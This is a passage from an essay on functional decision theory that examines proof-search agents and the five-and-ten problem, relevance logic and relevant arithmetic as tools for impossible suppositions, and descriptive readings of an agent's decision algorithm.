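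To know that no proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action rather than a practical program. A more serious worry is that in classical logic, "P → Q" is true whenever P is false. If PA could prove that the agent defects, it could therefore also prove that cooperating yields 3, or anything else.

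### Five dollars or ten

The simplest case where this goes wrong is a choice between $5 and $10, where the agent gets whichever it takes. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent, based on a design by Vladimir Slepnev, that finds one provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. It should prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $10.

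Suppose, though, that the agent can prove that it takes the $5. Then it can also prove that it doesn't take the $10, so adding the premise "I take the $10" gives a contradiction. By explosion, a contradiction implies every statement, including "I get nothing", so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is a theorem. "If I take the $10, I get $10" is also a theorem, but an agent that proves the former first will compare $5 with nothing and take the $5. Vacuism is a practical problem here because the agent ends up $5 worse off even though it has proved nothing false.

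It may seem that an agent would never come to prove that it takes the $5 in the first place. But a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows how the proof can bring about its own truth. The theorem applies to any sentence S:

If PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S.

The statement "if PA proves S, then S" means that PA is reliable about S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only for the sentences S that it also proves. In the following argument, S is "the agent takes the $5".

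1. PA proves that if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5. The agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose that PA proves S.
3. Then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, since it can take only one.
4. By explosion, PA proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.
5. The agent finds this proof before it finds any other payoff for the $10.
6. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, so S is true.
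7. PA can itself carry out the reasoning from step 2 to step 6, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. Since PA proves only truths, the agent takes the $5.

Steps 1 and 5 infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it. A contributor to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* suspects that the whole difficulty comes from conflating the two. Benson-Tilsen agrees that these steps can't always be taken. If they could, the same reasoning would show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. The steps require the agent to know a good deal about the order of its own search, in particular that it would find a proof of "$10 leads to $0" before a proof of any other payoff. The argument therefore doesn't show that every agent of this type takes the $5.

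It does happen to some agents, however. Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012) constructed one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent can take action 1, which yields 5, or another action, which yields 10. A separate program gives it a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The program searches only for a proof of the sentence X: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds the proof and the agent takes action 1. That makes X true, because the first half is correct and the second half has a false if-clause. So PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof, takes action 1, and gets 5 instead of 10.

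This program is malicious by design, since it ignores every natural proof. But cousin_it points out that a similar one could arise by accident. Suppose the environment does a long calculation before paying out the 10. The natural proof that taking the 10 is better then has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. It seems harmless to make the agent look first at actions with short proofs, but a designer who did so could end up with an agent that takes the 5.

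### Repairs

One proposed repair is to define spurious proofs and ignore them. A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested rejecting "if P then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Whether a conditional is a sensible guide to action shouldn't depend on how long its proof is in a particular formal system.

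Slepnev's post fixes this with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe", which he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent first asks the oracle whether the proof system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. A sound system, meaning one that proves only truths, can therefore never prove that the agent won't take a given action, so explosion can't be used to prove arbitrary consequences of that action.

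In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the system can prove from the source code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If it also proved that one-boxing yields $42, the two payoffs for one-boxing would contradict each other, so it would have proved that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box because of the chicken rule, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can therefore prove only the correct payoffs, and the agent one-boxes.

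Soares and Fallenstein's ordering of outcomes from best to worst has a similar effect. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action. By explosion, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent checks that outcome first, so it would either take the action, which contradicts the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome, which is no loss. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the simple agents he studies, the only search order that guarantees the best payoff is one that starts with the best possible outcome for every action. He regards this as another form of the chicken rule.

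He is not entirely happy with the rule. The agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The alternatives that the agent considers are also odd. PA proves "A() = a → E() = o" exactly when o holds in every model of PA in which A() outputs a. A model is a mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, and besides the ordinary numbers there are non-standard models with extra elements, some of which can pass for proofs of false statements. These models serve as impossible worlds, and the chicken rule ensures that every action occurs in at least one of them. But in some of them, the agent takes the action only because a fake proof triggered the chicken rule, and it is strange to judge an action by what happens when the agent takes it for that reason.

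Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explains which agents are vulnerable to explosion. An agent that settles for good enough needs only a proof that its action will reach its goal. It is safe because it does take that action, which makes the proof's if-clause true. A maximising agent is vulnerable because it has to compare its action with others that it doesn't take. An agent that takes a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better is also vulnerable. If its fallback is the $10, it may prove that taking the $10 yields $1 and switch to the $5.

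Best-first search can be seen as settling for a good enough outcome, where the standard for good enough starts at the best possible outcome and gradually falls. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses a related method, in which the agent proves statements of the form "if I take a, I get at least u". If the proof system is sound, the statement must be true of the action the agent takes. So in Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts on a proof that it will get at least $1,000,000 must get at least that much. These agents avoid the mistake without learning what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

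Soares and Fallenstein show that the best-first procedure can give the wrong answer about another agent's best action. In their example, an agent always outputs Low, which yields 1, when Med would yield 2 and High would yield 3. PA proves that the agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that choosing Med yields 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. The procedure is reliable only about its own choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it captures what a different output would lead to.

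### Modal UDT

Slepnev and others later restated the method in provability logic, where a box in front of a sentence means that the sentence is provable. Löb's theorem is a general law of this logic. Agents and decision problems become formulas, and the agent, called modal UDT, runs the same search from best outcome to worst. Its description mentions an oracle, but a finite procedure can calculate what it does in a given problem.

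Modal UDT has an optimality theorem for fair problems, in which the outcome provably depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose. For every fair problem in this language, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best available outcome. The simplest proof adds an axiom stating which outcome each action leads to, but this gives the agent the information it was supposed to work out. A sufficiently strong assumption about PA's consistency also works, which makes the theorem more impressive. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival in the same language, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

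No version is best on every problem, because for any version there is a fair problem that gives the large reward for whatever that version doesn't do. The theorem also fails for some problems in which the predictor works by trying to prove what the agent will do, rather than by running the agent's program. For one pair of such problems, no agent of this kind can do as well as possible on both. This matters for FDT because its supposed advantage is in problems with predictors.

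### The four questions

Where FDT and CDT disagree, proof search gives FDT's verdicts. The agent takes one box when the predictor runs its program, and it cooperates with its twin. In the smoking lesion, the verdict depends on what the agent knows. If it has the environment's code, and the code computes the cancer without calling A(), PA proves that smoking adds $1,000, so the agent smokes. Suppose instead that this part of the code is missing and the agent has only a perfect regularity as an extra axiom: people smoke if and only if they have the lesion, and get cancer if and only if they have the lesion. The agent can then prove "if I smoke, I get cancer" and "if I abstain, I don't", so it abstains.

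An agent facing a predictor who checks a perfectly reliable gene would likewise take one box, although FDT recommends taking both, because a logical implication holds whenever its two sides go together, for whatever reason. Given regularities as axioms, the method behaves like EDT. It behaves like FDT only if the agent's information already separates what depends on A() from what accompanies it, and making that distinction was much of the graph's purpose.

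Other repairs push the agent towards CDT. Several readers proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that it could never prove that it won't take some action. As cousin_it replied, this helps only if all copies of the agent share the same random event, and arranging that amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. If the copies randomise independently, one copy's two-boxing at random gives no information about what the predictor's copy does, so the contents of the box stay fixed and the agent reasons as a CDT agent would. Benson-Tilsen also mentions proving what payoff any program that took a given action would get. This avoids spurious proofs in his simple universes, but he sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

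The method works for some predictors that are not copies of the agent. In principle, it can handle a twin written in another programming language, since the agent needs only a proof that their outputs match. It can also handle an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, if E() computes expected payoffs. With the payoffs above, PA can prove that cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. That opponent's behaviour is defined in terms of A(), but if the predictor is a human with a rough impression of the agent, nothing in the axioms fixes what she would have forecast if A() had output something else. The agent then has no proof to act on. In that case, Slepnev's instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair", while Soares and Fallenstein's procedure returns the first action on its list.

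Replacing proofs with probabilities over mathematical statements doesn't remove the fault, because the agent then has to condition on something it gives zero or near-zero probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats spurious proofs as another form of the same problem.

Proof search may also fail when two agents that use it face each other. Slepnev reported in 2011 that he could handle players with the same program and the same payoffs, but had no way to approach the problem when the payoffs differed. In the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one participant expects two such agents to be unable to predict each other and concludes that "Modal UDT is single player only". Another disagrees, citing work on programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program cooperates.

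Two programs of that kind cooperate, by Löb's theorem. If PA proved that both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate. PA therefore proves "if it is provable that both cooperate, they do", and hence, by the theorem, that they do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for programs with limited time and memory, so the result doesn't depend on an oracle. This is real progress on agents that are not exact copies. But these programs follow a rule written for one game and don't evaluate what would happen if they defected, so they cooperate without making the comparison that FDT requires.

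Proof search selects an act, but treating that act as the rational one to do now assumes that the agent should evaluate its program rather than its present act. Schwarz's blackmail case casts doubt on this assumption, and nothing in the method justifies it.

The method also can't help an agent that already knows its choice. The nearly certain one-boxer in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper still has a view about what two-boxing would have brought her, but a proof-searching agent that could prove it was going to one-box could prove anything about two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when an algorithm outputs something other than what it actually outputs, and how far the failure spreads, but they doubt that the question has a meaningful answer. Proof search in classical logic can't answer it, because a single false premise proves everything in that logic.

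## Relevance logic: stopping a false premise from proving everything

An obvious response to the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Relevance logics are paraconsistent logics that also require premises to be relevant to the conclusion. An FDT agent who reasoned in one could suppose that her function returns something it provably doesn't, and the contradiction alone wouldn't commit her to anything about the boxes. But she also needs arithmetic, and ordinary calculation can lead her to many of the same absurd conclusions.

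### How a contradiction comes to imply everything

The philosopher C. I. Lewis justified explosion with a short argument. Here is a version for an agent whose supposition about δ contradicts what she can prove:

1. δ returns one-boxing, and δ does not return one-boxing.
2. So δ returns one-boxing.
3. So either δ returns one-boxing or the opaque box is full of sand.
4. By line 1 again, δ does not return one-boxing.
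5. So the opaque box is full of sand.

The last step uses disjunctive syllogism, which lets you infer B from "A or B" and "not A". Most relevance logicians reject this rule. It normally works because "not A" rules out A, but someone who has assumed both A and "not A" hasn't ruled out A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* calls this rejection one of the most controversial aspects of the subject.

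Losing disjunctive syllogism would limit what an FDT agent can infer. If she knows that δ returns either one-boxing or two-boxing, and supposes that it doesn't return one-boxing, she can't conclude that it returns two-boxing. She has to suppose that directly. Neil Tennant's Core Logic keeps disjunctive syllogism and avoids explosion by restricting how proofs can be chained together. That isn't obviously better for an agent who has to chain her reasoning from the function to the forecast and from the forecast to the payoff.

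Relevance logicians write A → B for "A relevantly implies B". Their best-known requirement is variable sharing: A → B can be a theorem only if A and B share a propositional variable, a letter standing for an arbitrary statement. So "p and not p" can't relevantly imply q. In *Variable-sharing as relevance*, Standefer proposes to define a relevant logic as one that meets this requirement and is closed under two rules. One lets you infer B from A → B and A, and the other lets you infer "A and B" from A and B separately.

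Some formulas that relevance logicians object to still satisfy variable sharing. One is p → (q → p), where q contributes nothing to the conclusion. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap therefore keep track of how a proof uses its premises. In their proof system for R, the best-known relevance logic, every premise has a number, and every line lists the numbers of the premises it depends on. You have proved A → B only if you used A to derive B.

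Neither requirement stops one false equation from implying another, because the axioms of arithmetic connect equations to each other, and a calculation that starts from a false equation uses it.

### Worlds where contradictions are true

Richard Routley and Robert Meyer gave these logics a semantics, an account of when their statements are true. Their models contain worlds where a statement and its negation are both true, and worlds where neither is. If "p and not p" is true at a world and q isn't, then "p and not p" doesn't imply q. Disjunctive syllogism fails at the same world, because p makes "p or q" true there and "not p" is also true, but q isn't.

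Inconsistent worlds don't remove every irrelevant implication, so Routley and Meyer also changed the truth condition for the arrow. It uses a relation R between three worlds:

A → B is true at world a if and only if, for all worlds b and c such that Rabc, either A is false at b or B is true at c.

On one family of interpretations, a supplies the connections, b supplies the supposition, and c contains the result of combining them. Mares (2006) gives a law of nature as the standard example of such a connection. If Newton's law of gravitation holds in our situation, we can infer from the existence of two pieces of matter that they attract each other. In Newcomb's problem, a could contain the fact that the predictor runs δ, b the supposition that δ returns two-boxing, and c the result that she forecasts two-boxing. Logicians obtain different relevance logics, some much weaker than others, by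 placing different conditions on R.

### What follows and what would be so

The arrow expresses what follows from what, whereas a counterfactual expresses what would be true if something else were. The two differ even for ordinary suppositions. "Suzy throws the rock" doesn't imply "the window shatters", because she might miss, but it can still be true that the window would have shattered if she had thrown it. In R, if A implies C, then "A and B" also implies C. Counterfactuals don't follow this rule. Even if the window would have shattered had Suzy thrown the rock, it might have stayed whole had she thrown it and somebody caught it.

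Mares and Fuhrmann (1995), in *A relevant theory of conditionals*, therefore keep the arrow and add a separate counterfactual. They combine Routley and Meyer's semantics with a selection function, which picks out the worlds that matter for a given supposition. Richard Routley and Val Plumwood had published a simpler theory of the same kind. If we write A > B for "if A were so, B would be so", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their truth conditions as follows:

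Routley and Plumwood: A > B is true if B is true at every selected world.

Mares and Fuhrmann: A > B is true if A → B is true at every selected world.

The two conditions differ over then-clauses that would have been true anyway. Suppose that 2 + 2 = 4 at all the worlds selected for "Suzy keeps her rock". Routley and Plumwood's condition makes it true that if she had kept her rock, 2 + 2 would have been 4. Mares and Fuhrmann's condition makes this true only if, at those worlds, 2 + 2 = 4 follows from her keeping the rock.

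Both theories allow false counterpossibles, which FDT requires. But the truth conditions don't determine which worlds to select. A common suggestion is to rank impossible worlds by similarity to ours, but that ranking needs its own defence. Another difficulty arises whichever worlds you select, because it comes from arithmetic.

### Supposing that δ(x) = 2

Let x be the agent's situation, and let 1 stand for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Suppose that δ in fact returns 1 and that the agent can prove this by calculation. She now supposes that it returns 2. The natural theory for working out the consequences is R♯ ("R-sharp"), Meyer's arithmetic, which adds the axioms of PA to the logic R. We extend it with a symbol for δ and the equations that compute it. The agent can then reason as follows.

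1. δ(x) = 1. She has calculated this.
2. δ(x) = 1 → (δ(x) = 2 → 1 = 2). This is an axiom of equality: if a thing equals 1, then if it also equals 2, 1 equals 2.
3. So δ(x) = 2 → 1 = 2.
4. 1 = 2 → 0 = 1, by subtracting 1 from both sides.
5. 0 = 1 → 0 = n for any number n, by multiplying both sides by n.
6. 0 = n → m = m + n for any number m, by adding m to both sides.
7. So δ(x) = 2 → m = m + n, for any m and n.

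Since m and n can be any numbers, the supposition implies every numerical equation. If p is the number that the predictor's program outputs, the supposition implies that p = 2, that p = 1 and that p = 3,000. The derivation is valid in relevance logic, because the agent used her supposition at every stage and never used explosion or disjunctive syllogism.

Meyer's results about R♯ confirm that 1 = 2 implies every equation between numbers. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) gives the general rule that, in R♯, a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. The difference between 1 and 2 is 1, which divides every integer.

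The rule also shows that false equations don't always have this effect. *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic* (Ferguson and Priest, 2021) quotes Meyer's favourite example, that 0 = 2 should not imply 0 = 1. On a clock with only two positions, 0 and 2 are the same position, but 0 and 1 are different. *Relevant Arithmetic* (Meyer, 1976) uses this clock to build a model with three truth values. Every theorem of R♯ has one of the two values that count as true, and 0 = 1 has the third, so R♯ doesn't prove 0 = 1. In the same model, 0 = 2 counts as true, so it can't imply 0 = 1.

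Choosing different numbers for the options blocks some derivations but doesn't solve the agent's problem. If one-boxing is 1 and two-boxing is 4, the supposition that she two-boxes gives 1 = 4, which implies only equations whose sides differ by a multiple of 3, so she can no longer derive 0 = 1,000,000. But it would be strange if her choice of labels affected what would happen. She can also still multiply both sides of 1 = 4 by 0 to get 0 = 0, add 1 to get 1 = 1, and replace one side with p, which does equal 1. So the supposition still implies that the predictor forecast one-boxing. It also implies that the predictor forecast two-boxing, since p = δ(x).

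Contributors to the journal issue that Ferguson and Priest introduce have worried about implications like this one, in which any equation implies that a number equals itself. Two of them argue that the usual notions of relevance are too coarse and propose a stricter one. Such implications are an immediate problem for a decision theory, because the probabilities of the two forecasts should add up to 1, but the agent has derived both forecasts from her supposition.

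An agent who works with a probability of 0.99 needs fractions, and they make the problem worse. Since 4/6 is the same number as 2/3, if 4/6 were equal to 1, 2/3 would be too. If a fraction equals 1 exactly when its top and bottom are equal, then 4 = 6 implies 2 = 3. That implication fails in R♯ because 6 − 4 doesn't divide 3 − 2. Slaney shows that no extension of R♯ to fractions can keep both ordinary reasoning about equality and the usual link between fractions and whole numbers without adding new theorems about whole numbers.

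He considers a stronger system, R♮, with an extra axiom that makes every false equation imply 0 = 1. The axiom allows a well-behaved theory of fractions and restores some ordinary mathematics, since Harvey Friedman had found a theorem of PA that R♯ doesn't prove. But in R♮, every false equation implies every other equation, whatever labels the agent chooses, so R♮ is worse than R♯ for supposing that δ returns something other than its actual output.

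### Counting how often you use a premise

Dropping an axiom called contraction from R♯ gives a weaker system in which 1 = 2 doesn't imply every equation. Contraction, which multiplication in R♯ depends on, takes you from A → (A → B) to A → B, so you can use a premise twice and count it once. To get from 0 = 1 to 0 = 2, for example, you use 0 = 1 to get 1 = 2, and then use it again to join the two equations. Without contraction, you have shown only that two copies of the premise imply 0 = 2.

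*Linear Arithmetic Desecsed* (Restall, Slaney and Meyer 1998) shows that without contraction, false equations never imply true ones. In this system, a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d. So δ(x) = 2 still implies that the predictor forecasts two-boxing, but no longer implies that she forecasts one-boxing. For a predictor who runs the agent's own function, this seems to be exactly what FDT needs.

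Relevant arithmetic is strong enough to be useful. Slaney's *On the irrationality of the square root of 2* proves that theorem in a relevant arithmetic without contraction. Ross Brady developed another arithmetic based on a logic weaker than R, and Ferguson and Priest report that it can consistently represent general recursion, which covers everything a computer program can calculate.

The rule about differences also has less welcome consequences. The following table applies both rules to the supposition that δ(x) = 2, when in fact δ(x) = 1.

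| Does the supposition imply that... | R♯ | Without contraction |
|---|---|---|
| a predictor running δ outputs 2? | yes | yes |
| a predictor running δ outputs 1? | yes | no |
| a predictor running δ outputs 0? | yes | yes |
| an unrelated program that in fact outputs 1 outputs 2? | yes | yes |
| an unrelated program that in fact outputs 5 outputs 7? | yes | no |

The supposition implies that 1 = 2, so any program that outputs 1 also outputs 2, whether it forecasts the agent's choice or counts the moons of the Earth. The system doesn't distinguish programs that depend on δ from programs that happen to output the same number. The similarity between a predictor's function and the agent's also makes no difference. If her program outputs 1, the supposition implies that it outputs 2, and if she has made a mistake and it outputs 2, the supposition implies that it outputs 1.

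Even with an exact copy, the agent can't always infer the box's contents from a supposed forecast. Say she can prove that the forecast is 1 and that the box contains $1,000,000. Supposing that the forecast is 2 then amounts to supposing that 1 = 2, and "the box contains $0" amounts to 1,000,000 = 0. The supposition doesn't imply this second equation, because its two sides differ by 1,000,000 rather than 1. It would if she counted in millions, since the equation would then be 1 = 0. She could add a separate axiom that if the forecast is 2, the box contains $0, but she would in effect be adding "1 = 2 implies 1,000,000 = 0" to her arithmetic.

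### Which mathematics to set aside

The derivation starts from the calculation that δ(x) = 1, so the agent can't derive 1 = 2 if she ignores that result while she supposes that δ(x) = 2. But the result follows from the equations that define δ and the rest of arithmetic, so she has to ignore some of these too. Once she has ignored enough that δ(x) = 1 is no longer provable, δ(x) = 2 doesn't contradict anything she still accepts, and she could use classical logic. Relevance logic makes a difference only if some contradiction remains, and what she can conclude depends mostly on the choice of what to ignore.

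The verdict depends on what the agent ignores. Suppose she keeps the fact that p = δ(x) and ignores the calculation of δ(x). Then "δ returns two-boxing" implies that the forecast is two-boxing and doesn't imply that it is one-boxing, which is the right answer for FDT. Now suppose that the predictor runs a similar function σ, with its own code, and that σ(x) = 1. She hasn't ignored any of the calculation of σ(x), so she can still calculate that the forecast is 1 whatever δ returns. She concludes that the box is full either way and takes both boxes. To let the forecast vary, she would also have to ignore part of the calculation of σ(x) and decide what σ would return instead.

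She could reach the same conclusion about an exact copy if her axioms describe it separately. The predictor's machine might run its own copy of the code, which she writes as δ′. If she ignores the calculation of δ(x) but keeps that of δ′(x), the forecast stays at 1. The two programs give the same outputs because their code is the same, but she has to decide that this connection matters more than the result of running either one. In the graph approach, somebody made this decision by drawing arrows from δ to both the act and the forecast.

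Even with relevant counterfactuals, the agent has to choose which theorems can fail. Suppose that the theorems of R♯ have the same standing as laws of logic, so that if B → C is a theorem, C is true at every world where B is true. The agent wants it to be true that if δ returned 2, the forecast would be 2. But "the forecast is 2" implies 1 = 2 in R♯, because she can prove that the forecast is 1. On Routley and Plumwood's theory, 1 = 2 is then true at every selected world. On Mares and Fuhrmann's, it follows from the supposition at every selected world. Either way, if δ returned 2, then 1 would equal 2 and every other equation would be true. She can avoid this only by allowing worlds where some of the theorems fail.

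Supposing only that δ(x) is not 1 doesn't help the agent. Meyer and Restall point out that in R♯, no negated equation implies an equation. Without disjunctive syllogism, she couldn't infer that the forecast is 2 from the fact that it is not 1.

People do sometimes make such choices well. Old calculus textbooks used infinitely small quantities that they treated as nonzero in one step and as zero in another. To find how fast t² changes, you let t grow by a tiny amount ε and divide the change in t² by ε, which requires ε to be nonzero. This gives 2t + ε. You then treat ε as zero and drop it, leaving 2t. A student who used both assumptions at once could derive anything, but keeping them in separate steps gives the right answer. So an inconsistent supposition can be useful if there is a rule for when to use each part of it. FDT doesn't yet have such a rule, and relevance logic doesn't supply one.

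### Choosing a logic to fit the answers

A participant in a summer fellows programme that MIRI helped to run also first thought of giving FDT a paraconsistent logic to block the bad inferences. The fellow came to think that this wouldn't be enough, even if the logic permitted exactly the inferences we find intuitive, because the choice of logic would be ad hoc, justified only by giving the answers we already wanted. A proper theory should say what counterpossibles mean, and that meaning should determine which of them are true. The fellow still thought different logics were worth studying, because one that came with such a semantics would complete the theory.

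The best reply is that relevance logic already has a semantics and wasn't designed for Newcomb's problem. Anderson and Belnap wanted proofs to use their premises, and Meyer wanted an arithmetic in which implication reflects real connections between statements. Logicians have proposed a number of interpretations of the semantics' relation between three worlds, including the one on which the first world supplies connections such as laws of nature. These proposals respond to critics who sometimes complain that the relation has no standard interpretation, whereas the two-place relation in the semantics of possibility and necessity has several.

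This is a good defence of the arrow, but it doesn't yet justify applying the arrow to FDT, because the meaning of "implies" doesn't settle which mathematics the agent should set aside. If someone chooses the selected worlds, or drops contraction, because the resulting forecast looks right, the fellow's complaint applies to that choice.

Some readers of the fellow's post questioned the demand. One argued that counterfactuals have no reality outside our thinking, so a theory of them should help us reach good outcomes and doesn't have to match some external fact. On this view, we may check a theory against human judgement because we have nothing else to check it against. That seems a reasonable way to test a finished method, but a logic has to produce definite answers before anyone can test whether acting on them works out well, and R♯ gives the agent two incompatible forecasts. Another commentator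 sympathetic to FDT thinks that concentrating on non-classical logics loses sight of the purpose of the suppositions, which was to make better decisions, and that without this purpose we have no way to choose among the logics.

Another objection is that FDT depends on what would happen if δ returned two-boxing, while derivations in R♯ show what follows from the statement that it does, and the two can differ. Philosophers who accept that some counterpossibles are false have stressed this distinction. Suppose a mathematician loses her job because she failed to prove a conjecture that, unknown to everyone, is false. Her colleagues say that if she had proved it, she would have kept the job. They are surely right, and pointing out that 0 = 1 follows from the conjecture would not refute them. In a logic class, though, it would be fine to say "if the conjecture were true, 0 would be 1". On this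 view, settings like the logic class are the only ones in which a valid argument from A to B guarantees that B would be true if A were.

A proponent of relevance logic can reply that FDT should use the relevant counterfactual, not the arrow, and that the arrow is for tracing connections within the selected worlds. This answers the charge as far as the theory's form goes. But the colleagues' judgement depends on keeping the facts about the department and dropping some mathematics, and they know how to do this without using any logic. The counterfactual has the right meaning only if the selection function does the same for δ.

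### Verdicts in the test cases

If the agent ignores the right calculation, she takes one box against a predictor who runs δ, and she cooperates with a twin who does. The smoking lesion is harder. If she writes the problem's perfect regularities as relevant implications, she abstains from smoking, as the proof-searching agent did. She can reason backwards in R, because "no lesion implies not smoking" is equivalent to "smoking implies having the lesion". For the same reason, she takes one box when the predictor checks a gene that is perfectly correlated with her choice.

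Relevance logic offers a way out that the proof searches in classical logic lacked. It distinguishes A → B from the weaker statement "either not A or B", which can be true without any connection between A and B. Ferguson and Priest quote Meyer as saying that good arguments "rest on connections, not facts". Suppose the agent records the link between smoking and the lesion as a bare regularity, "either you don't smoke or you have the lesion". If she now supposes that she smokes, she would need disjunctive syllogism to conclude that she has the lesion. Relevance logic doesn't allow that inference, so she smokes.

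But the lesion causes people to smoke, so the link between them is more than a bare regularity. If a law of nature is a standard example of a connection, she should record this link as a connection, and then she can reason from the effect back to the cause. She could move to a relevant logic that doesn't allow the reversal, such as Graham Priest's N₄, but N₄ is very weak. Choosing it because it gives the right verdict on smoking would also be a clear case of what the MIRI fellow complained about.

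Relevance logic can turn FDT into either of its rivals, depending on what the agent records and ignores. She gets EDT's verdicts if she records every reliable regularity as an implication and reasons in both directions, and CDT's if she holds fixed everything except what her physical act causes. FDT's verdicts lie between these, and she gets them by recording the predictor's link to δ as a connection and ignoring the lesion's link to her choice. But the logic was supposed to help her draw that distinction.

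When a predictor only resembles the agent, relevance logic gives her either an answer that depends on numerical labels or no change in the forecast. She doesn't get a probability such as 0.99 in either case, because an implication either holds or doesn't, while the predictor's likelihood of matching a different output is a matter of degree. The agent would need a separate theory of how likely each forecast is under an impossible supposition, and that theory would supply what FDT's defenders wanted from the logic.

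Relevance logic does not settle which conditionals it is rational to act on. In Schwarz's blackmail case, an agent can accept that if her function returned "refuse", she would be less likely to receive threats. She can also accept that if she refused the threat she has already received, she would be ruined. Both conditionals can be true in the same relevance logic, and a causal decision theorist can use that logic too. Under FDT, the agent should act on the first conditional, but this requires an argument beyond an account of implication.

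## Contingent readings, impossible worlds and changed meanings

The graph, the proof searches and the relevance logics all start from the supposition that a function returns something it doesn't. Kocurek questions whether most agents need to suppose this. He favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He first argues that "my decision algorithm" can be a description rather than a name, and that an agent could have had a different algorithm. He then argues that an agent who does have to suppose something impossible can still reason about it by letting some of her words change their meanings.

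### A name or a description

There are eight planets. The number of planets could have been odd, since there could have been nine, but eight could not have been odd. Philosophers call "eight" a rigid designator because it picks out the same thing in every situation we describe, unlike "the number of planets", which isn't rigid and picks out different numbers in different situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares use δ rigidly, as the name of one function. If that function returns one-boxing, it couldn't have returned two-boxing. Kocurek suggests using a description instead. Let δ̂ be whichever function the agent runs in a given world. Then "δ̂ returns two-boxing" is true in every world where she runs a function that returns two-boxing, and there are plenty of possible worlds like that. The supposition is merely false, and the standard account of counterfactuals can deal with it. (In philosophers'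 terms, this is the *de dicto* reading, and the one about a particular function is *de re*.)

Schwarz had already asked in 2018 why the theory needs a mathematical falsehood. He proposed that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents are of that kind, and although they may not follow FDT, he couldn't see why that would matter. He noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares make their agent certain that she follows FDT and hold this fixed whatever she supposes. He guessed that they had a reason, but they hadn't given it.

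Kocurek adds that most agents don't know how they make decisions. What would happen if a particular function had a different output matters to you only if you are certain that you run that function. If you aren't, your calculation should reflect your uncertainty, which it does if you pick out the function by description rather than by name.

According to Kocurek, the description is arguably enough for FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. In the last case, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He follows a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. You can stay in Damascus and have a peaceful evening, or spend an exhausting night fleeing to Aleppo. CDT gives no stable advice, because the more confident you are that you will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. The FDT agent stays, because if her algorithm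 returned "flee", the book would probably list Aleppo and she would lose a night's sleep for nothing. This reasoning involves nothing impossible if she could have had a different algorithm.

### When the difference begins

Kocurek describes the algorithm's output as, in effect, a common cause of the agent's decision and the forecast. On the contingent reading, a CDT agent could therefore do the calculation with her own causal graph by setting her predisposition instead of her act. In Newcomb's problem, the predisposition influences both the act and the forecast, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The lesion and the gene come before the predisposition, so setting it doesn't change them. The agent therefore smokes, and she takes both boxes when the predictor checks genes.

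These results depend on when the supposed difference begins, which Kocurek doesn't discuss. When we ask what would have happened if something had been different, we usually keep the past as it was until shortly before the difference. Suppose the predictor examined you on Monday and you choose on Friday. If you had become a two-boxer on Thursday, Monday's forecast would have been the same, and taking the second box would have gained you $1,000. To get FDT's verdict, you have to suppose that you were already a two-boxer on Monday.

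You also have to avoid asking why you would have been one. You would probably have had a different gene, and then the predictor who checks genes would have made a different forecast. Intervening on the predisposition deals with both difficulties, since it sets your algorithm from before the forecast and cuts the arrows into the algorithm. This rule is reasonable, and Pearl's method already provides it.

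### Twins who arose independently

The contingent reading has difficulty with cases where nothing connects two agents except the function they share. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If a member of each species plays the prisoner's dilemma against the other, and both compute the same function, each should cooperate according to FDT.

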